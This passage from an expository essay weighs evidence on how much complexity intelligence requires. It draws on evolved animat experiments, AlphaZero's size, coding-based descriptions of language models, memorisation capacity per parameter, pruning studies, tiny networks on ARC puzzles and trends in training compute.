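In version 1, only a wide block can cover both sensors at once, so one reading can be enough to tell it from a narrow block. In version 4, the animal has to combine what it sensed over at least three steps. Integrated information was higher in the versions that required more memory, and highest in version 4. All eight runs that scored above 90% in version 4 had evolved integrated brains.

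Version 1 is the clearest evidence that not every improvement needs more complexity of this kind. Thirteen runs reached a perfect score, seven of them with no integrated information. In one of those seven, the brain first became more integrated as its score improved, but then it lost all its integration and its score jumped.

Limiting the animals' bodies had much the same effect as making the game harder. When the researchers disabled one of the two sensors in version 1, animals could no longer recognise a wide block at a glance and had to rely on memory. Their brains evolved more integrated information than those of animals with two sensors, although their average score fell to 83%. Disabling one of the two movement units also led to more integration, because the animals had to coordinate their movements over several steps. These animals also played less well on average. The minimum therefore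 depends on the animal's body as well as its surroundings.

The minimum also depends on how many units a brain may have. Albantakis and colleagues point out that a network without integration could in principle solve any task, given enough units and time. Integrated networks have an advantage when units are scarce, because the same few units can perform several functions in combination. A designer could replace an integrated brain with a larger one that has no feedback between its units, exchanging one kind of complexity for another. The experiments support a minimum amount of integration for a particular task, type of circuit and size of brain, but not one that applies to every capable system.

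Extra integration might still help when circumstances change. Albantakis and Tononi (2015), in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, took simulated animals that already played one version of the game perfectly and added blocks of new widths. When the new rules were consistent with the old ones, animals with integrated brains at first lost less of their score than animals without integration, recovered faster and still did better 30,000 generations later. Coping with new rules is closer to general intelligence than playing one fixed game. But the animals recovered through mutation and selection over thousands of generations, and no individual animal learned to play the new version.

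## Artificial networks: stored facts, reasoning and size, 2017 to 2026

The simulated animals had brains of at most 12 units, shaped by evolution rather than training. Trained artificial neural networks can be millions of times larger, and researchers can copy them, remove parts and test them again. Researchers usually measure a network's size by its number of *parameters*, the values that training adjusts.

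AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone, is the clearest case of a large network with a short description. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained it on 44 million games against itself in nine hours. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, which had won the 2016 computer chess championship, winning 28 and losing none.

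McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe the network as a stack of 20 layers. A typical layer applies two sets of filters, each with 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 parameters, so the stack has roughly

20 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 ≈ 23.6 million parameters

Listing them at 32 bits each would take about 94 megabytes. Even if the rules, training program, random seed and number of steps took one megabyte, a high estimate for a compact program, the list would still be about 94 times as long.

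The original run may not be exactly repeatable, because thousands of chips worked in parallel and small timing differences could change which games the network learned from. But a slower version that does everything in a fixed order should produce a network of similar strength. One such network is enough to show that superhuman chess doesn't need a long description.

The short description takes more computing time to use, which is the same trade of length against time that Levin's search makes. The training games occupied 5,000 chips for nine hours, or about five years on a single chip. Someone who has only the short description must repeat that work before making a good move, whereas AlphaZero took 40 milliseconds per move in its training games. The parameters also save time during play. AlphaZero needed to examine only about 80,000 positions a second, compared with about 70 million for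 Stockfish, because its network is much better at picking out the moves worth examining.

McGrath and colleagues studied what the network had learned from all that computing. At many points in training, they tried to predict familiar chess concepts, such as king safety, from the activity of the network's units. They could predict many concepts more accurately from the inner layers than from the board position given to the network. Early in training, the network's evaluations depended mainly on which pieces each side had, and king safety and mobility became important only later. The concepts developed in a very similar way in a second training run, which suggests that they come more from the game and the learning procedure than from the random seed.

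A long computation doesn't always produce structure that a network can learn. Finzi and colleagues tested this with rows of 64 cells, each on or off, in which a fixed rule sets every cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits can specify any of them. The team trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the models soon learned everything there was to learn. Under rule 30 they made no progress. Under rule 54 they kept improving throughout training and absorbed far more structure than under the other two. The three rules have equally short descriptions and ran for the same number of steps, so neither the length of the description nor the number of steps determines how much a network can learn from the result.

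### Describing a language model

A language model learns from a large collection of text to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Unlike AlphaZero, it takes in facts from outside, such as people's birthdays, so the obvious description of the trained model includes its training text.

A description of a model that includes its training text is often longer than the model itself. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters, which takes about 32 gigabytes on disk. Its training text had 15 trillion tokens and takes about 7 terabytes, over 200 times as much. Ordinary compression would not close that gap, so listing the parameters gives a shorter description. The model therefore can't hold all its training text, only a small part of it and patterns that run through the whole.

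A list of a network's parameters can still be much longer than necessary to describe the network. If a network with billions of parameters is trained on only a few sentences, a short program and those sentences are enough to reproduce it, even though its parameters will look almost as irregular as any other network's.

*Prequential coding* describes a network through its training. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender uses the network's predictions to compress the first batch of text and sends it, and both then train their copies on that batch. They repeat this with each new batch until the receiver has both the text and the trained network. If the network gives batch x the probability P(x) just before training on it, that batch takes log₂(1/P(x)) bits to send. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) points out that the two sides must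 also make the same random choices, or their networks will differ.

The drawback is that all these bits encode the text, and none directly encode the parameters, as *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) emphasises. The message keeps getting longer even after the network stops learning, because every batch contains unpredictable details.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a way to leave most of those details out. Their method uses two networks, a teacher that trains on real text and a student that never sees it. At each step the student generates a numbered series of possible texts, and the method selects one in such a way that the selected texts follow the teacher's probabilities. The student then trains on that text. The message records only the number of the selected text, and the receiver can regenerate the text from the same random seed. If Q is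 the teacher's probability for a text and P is the student's, each step costs about

Σ Q(x) · log₂( Q(x) / P(x) ) bits, summed over all possible texts x

Suppose the next symbol is A or B. If the student gives each a probability of one half and the teacher is certain of A, the step adds about one bit to the message. If both networks give each symbol one half, the step adds only a small overhead, whereas prequential coding would use a full bit to encode whichever symbol came next. The length of the message therefore reflects what the student has yet to learn from the teacher, and not details that neither can predict.

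This code takes about one bit per parameter for language models whose size is well matched to their amount of training text. A model with a billion parameters would need about a billion bits, whereas listing its parameters at 16 bits each would take 16 billion. The description contains a long series of choices that has the same effect as the training text, but none of the text itself. It specifies the student, whose predictions are close to the teacher's but not identical. Qiu and colleagues calculated the lengths without sending any networks, since finding the right samples could take too long.

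They also found that, among models that predict text equally well, larger ones have much shorter codes. Adding parameters made these networks structurally more complex but shortened their best known description. A likely reason is that larger networks learn more from each example and so need less guidance.

At about one bit per parameter, a larger and better model still needs a longer code to describe it than a smaller and worse one, provided that each model's size is well balanced with the amount of text it was trained on. This pattern fits the correlation claim but can't establish the increment claim, because the length of a code is only an upper limit on a model's Kolmogorov complexity.

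### Bits per parameter

To find out how much a network has stored, researchers need training data whose information content they know exactly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented people and wrote short biographies of them. They picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random from fixed lists, with 67,200, 200, 300, 100 and 263 entries. The facts about one person therefore contain

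log₂ 67,200 + log₂ 200 + log₂ 300 + log₂ 100 + log₂ 263 ≈ 47 bits

and the name adds a few more. The researchers calculated the least number of bits a network must have stored to know these facts as accurately as it did. They didn't count its knowledge of how to write the sentences around them.

A network trained on each fact about 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network with 100 million parameters can store the details of about four million of these invented people. Networks trained on each fact only 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter. With enough training, networks with different designs all came close to 2 bits, including some that lacked a standard component, so the number of parameters affected storage much more than their arrangement did.

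Morris and colleagues trained networks on random strings of tokens instead. Random strings have no patterns, so a network can predict them better than chance only if it has memorised them. The number of bits memorised is

bits in the data − bits needed to encode the data with the network's help

The team gave each network more and more strings until the amount it memorized stopped rising. The limit averaged about 3.6 bits per parameter. It was 3.51 when each parameter was stored in 16 bits and 3.83 when each was stored in 32, so doubling the storage raised the limit by only 9%.

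Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that the network could connect with the right person, whereas Morris and colleagues counted everything that helped it reproduce a string. The names and wording in biographies also take up some capacity. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the approach of Morris and colleagues but made the networks memorise random labels, and found only 0.78 bits per parameter. So no single capacity per parameter holds for every task and training method.

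For a language model with 7 billion parameters, the figures give:

| | Bits per parameter | Total bits | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space on disk, at 16 bits per parameter | 16 | 112 billion | 14 |
| Random strings | 3.6 | 25 billion | 3.2 |
| Facts met 1,000 times in training | 2 | 14 billion | 1.8 |
| Facts met 100 times in training | 1 | 7 billion | 0.9 |
| Random labels | 0.78 | 5.5 billion | 0.7 |

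The figure for random strings is the least certain at this size because the largest network measured in that table had only 6.9 million parameters.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. A real model with capacity for that much won't store all of it, because its training text also contains a lot of useless material. In one of their tests, seven eighths of the training text was junk, which cut the number of useful facts the networks stored by a factor of 20. Labelling the useful text, much as a website's name might, reduced the loss to a factor of two. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database.

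The increment claim roughly holds for stored knowledge. Unrelated facts can't be compressed, so a network needs about twice the capacity to store twice as many. General ability may work differently. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on ordinary text, the networks memorised passages until they ran out of space, then began to replace some of those details with general patterns. Limited capacity can therefore lead a network to learn patterns that also apply to new text, much as the genomic bottleneck may favour compact rules in brains.

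### Cutting parameters out

If knowledge takes up most of a network's capacity, removing parameters should damage memory before it damages reasoning. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, tested this by *pruning*, which sets the less important parameters to zero. Their main tests used four language models with 13 to 33 billion parameters. Some questions required the models to recall facts from training. Others came with a passage that contained the answer, and in one test the passage gave an invented answer that contradicted the real one, so a model that answered from memory would be marked wrong. The team also showed the models items sorted into classes by a simple rule and asked them to sort new ones.

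The table gives the share of parameters that the researchers could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

| Task | Source of the answer | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | Memory | 30% |
| Questions from web searches | Memory | 40% |
| Trivia questions with a passage | Passage or memory | 50% |
| Search questions with a passage | Passage or memory | 60% |
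| Questions with an invented answer in the passage | Passage only | 70% |
| Sorting items after seeing examples | Examples | 60% |

Jin and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared larger and smaller models trained separately, so pruning alone doesn't explain it. Much of a language model's size seems to go toward storing facts. But finding an answer in a passage takes little reasoning, and a model with 33 billion parameters still has about 13 billion after pruning removes 60% of them, so the experiment shows which abilities fail first but not how small a good reasoner could be.

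In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tried to remove memorised material more selectively. They measured how sharply a network's errors increase when its parameters shift in different directions, and used this to separate the parts of the network used for many kinds of text from those used only for particular passages. After they removed the passage-specific parts, the networks recited much less of their training text but kept much of their ability to reason and to use facts given in the prompt.

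The edited networks recalled facts less well, as expected, but they also did worse at arithmetic. In one example, the original network continued a series of numbers in steps of ten (008, 018, 028 and so on), while an edited version went from 008 to 019, continued in tens for a while, and then jumped from 059 to 071. Arithmetic seems to depend on specialised parts of the network that few other tasks use, perhaps as a person who calculates depends on multiplication tables. A network can therefore use different parts for memory and reasoning, but a task that people regard as reasoning may still rely on parts that look like memory.

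Patients with frontal brain damage reasoned worse than healthy people who knew about as many words. The pruned networks, by contrast, failed at recall but could still use new information in simpler ways. Both results would be unlikely if knowledge and reasoning were the same ability.

### Very small networks on ARC puzzles

Researchers can also build a small network from the start and give it puzzles that require little knowledge, such as Chollet's ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Researchers now call the original set ARC-AGI-1, and ARC-AGI-2 is a harder successor.

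In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced the *Tiny Recursive Model*, or TRM, which has about 7 million parameters. It starts with a draft answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. The network updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, then repeats this process up to 16 times. It reuses the same parameters at every step, so it needs more computing time instead of more parameters.

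An earlier system of this kind, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, had 27 million parameters and used a separate network for each of these two jobs. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports that it solved 40.3% of ARC-AGI-1, while TRM solved 44.6% with a single network and about a quarter as many parameters.

Isaac Liao and Albert Gu went further with CompressARC, described in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025). It has only 76,000 parameters and is not trained before it is given a puzzle. It then adjusts its parameters to find a short description of that one puzzle, including the missing grid. If the second grid in each pair is a mirror image of the first, a description that uses the rule "reflect" is shorter than one that lists every coloured square, and the same rule fills in the missing grid. CompressARC sometimes succeeds with only two example pairs. Because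 it starts each puzzle without any learned parameters, its program is a complete description of it.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from the organisation that runs the tests, gives scores for TRM and CompressARC. The table includes two of OpenAI's large language models for comparison. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from ARC Prize's results page in July 2026, and the one for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's own table in September 2026.

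| | Parameters | Training before the test | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | none | 20% | – |
| TRM | 7 million | ARC puzzles | 45% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | unpublished | broad | – | 92.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | unpublished | broad | – | 95.0% |

The main objection to the small networks is that they are narrow. TRM trained on puzzles of the same type and can't do anything else. It also receives a label identifying the puzzle, which *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) calls identity conditioning. A label that TRM has not trained on carries no information, so TRM has to train on a new puzzle's examples before it can attempt the puzzle. CompressARC avoids that training, but Liao and Gu call its design heavily engineered. Its designers built in much of what helps with coloured grids, which counts against a learner's efficiency on Chollet's definition.

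TRM's drop from 45% to 8% on the harder set also suggests that its method doesn't extend far. The large models solve nearly all of those puzzles and can also write programs and answer questions in many fields. So the small networks don't refute the floor claim, but they do show that a system can solve a fair share of unfamiliar grid puzzles with at most a thousandth as many parameters as a 7-billion-parameter language model.

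The large models' scores can't show how many parameters the puzzles require either, because these models also store many facts that are useless for coloured grids and may have trained on many similar puzzles. Their sizes are also uncertain because they are unpublished. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tries to estimate such sizes from how many facts a model has stored, which makes sense only because factual knowledge is closely tied to the number of parameters. Scores on reasoning puzzles would be a poor basis for these estimates, since TRM shows that a tiny network can score respectably.

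### Larger training runs and cheaper ones

Developers have made AI systems more capable partly by training larger networks on more data. AlphaZero needed a separate network for each of its three games, while a single large language model can now translate, write programs and solve grid puzzles. This agrees with Sutton's view that general methods gain the most from growing computing power. But a larger training run usually increases several things at once. Finzi and colleagues use the common approximation

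training computation ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the result is a number of arithmetic operations. For the model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives about 7 × 10²³ operations. If the next model has twice as many parameters and twice as much text, it takes four times the computation, and its better scores don't reveal how much the extra parameters contributed.

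The computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 it took 44 times fewer operations to train a network to the standard of AlexNet, which had greatly improved the recognition of objects in photographs in 2012. The number of operations fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. For more recent AI systems, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about 3 a year.

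Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models that had taken different tests on a common scale of ability. As a check on their main analysis, they looked for later models that matched an earlier one with less training computation. The computation required fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. They had few models to compare and consider this method quite unreliable. Because the reductions compound, the uncertainty grows over time. After three years, a fixed score would need 1/27 of the original computation if the requirement fell threefold each year, and 1/1,000 if it fell tenfold.

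Both trends can continue together, because developers can use the computation they save for larger training runs. Neither trend directly measures complexity. By the formula above, a tenfold reduction in computation could come from using a network with a tenth of the parameters, or from training the same network, with the same number of parts, on a tenth of the text.

A smaller network that matches an older, larger one shows that the older network was bigger than its score required. Each such result lowers the known upper limit on m(L), the least complexity that a given level of intelligence requires. A record set by a very large network does not establish a lower limit, because a smaller network may reach the same score a few years later. The history of scaling is therefore good evidence that size and ability have tended to rise together, but weak evidence that ability requires networks that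 large.

Morris and colleagues note that for several years the amount of training text grew while the number of parameters in language models stayed in the billions. If models improved during those years without many more parameters, their structural complexity may not have risen much. They could still have stored more, since Allen-Zhu and Li found that a network of fixed size stores about twice as many facts when each fact appears 1,000 times in training instead of 100.
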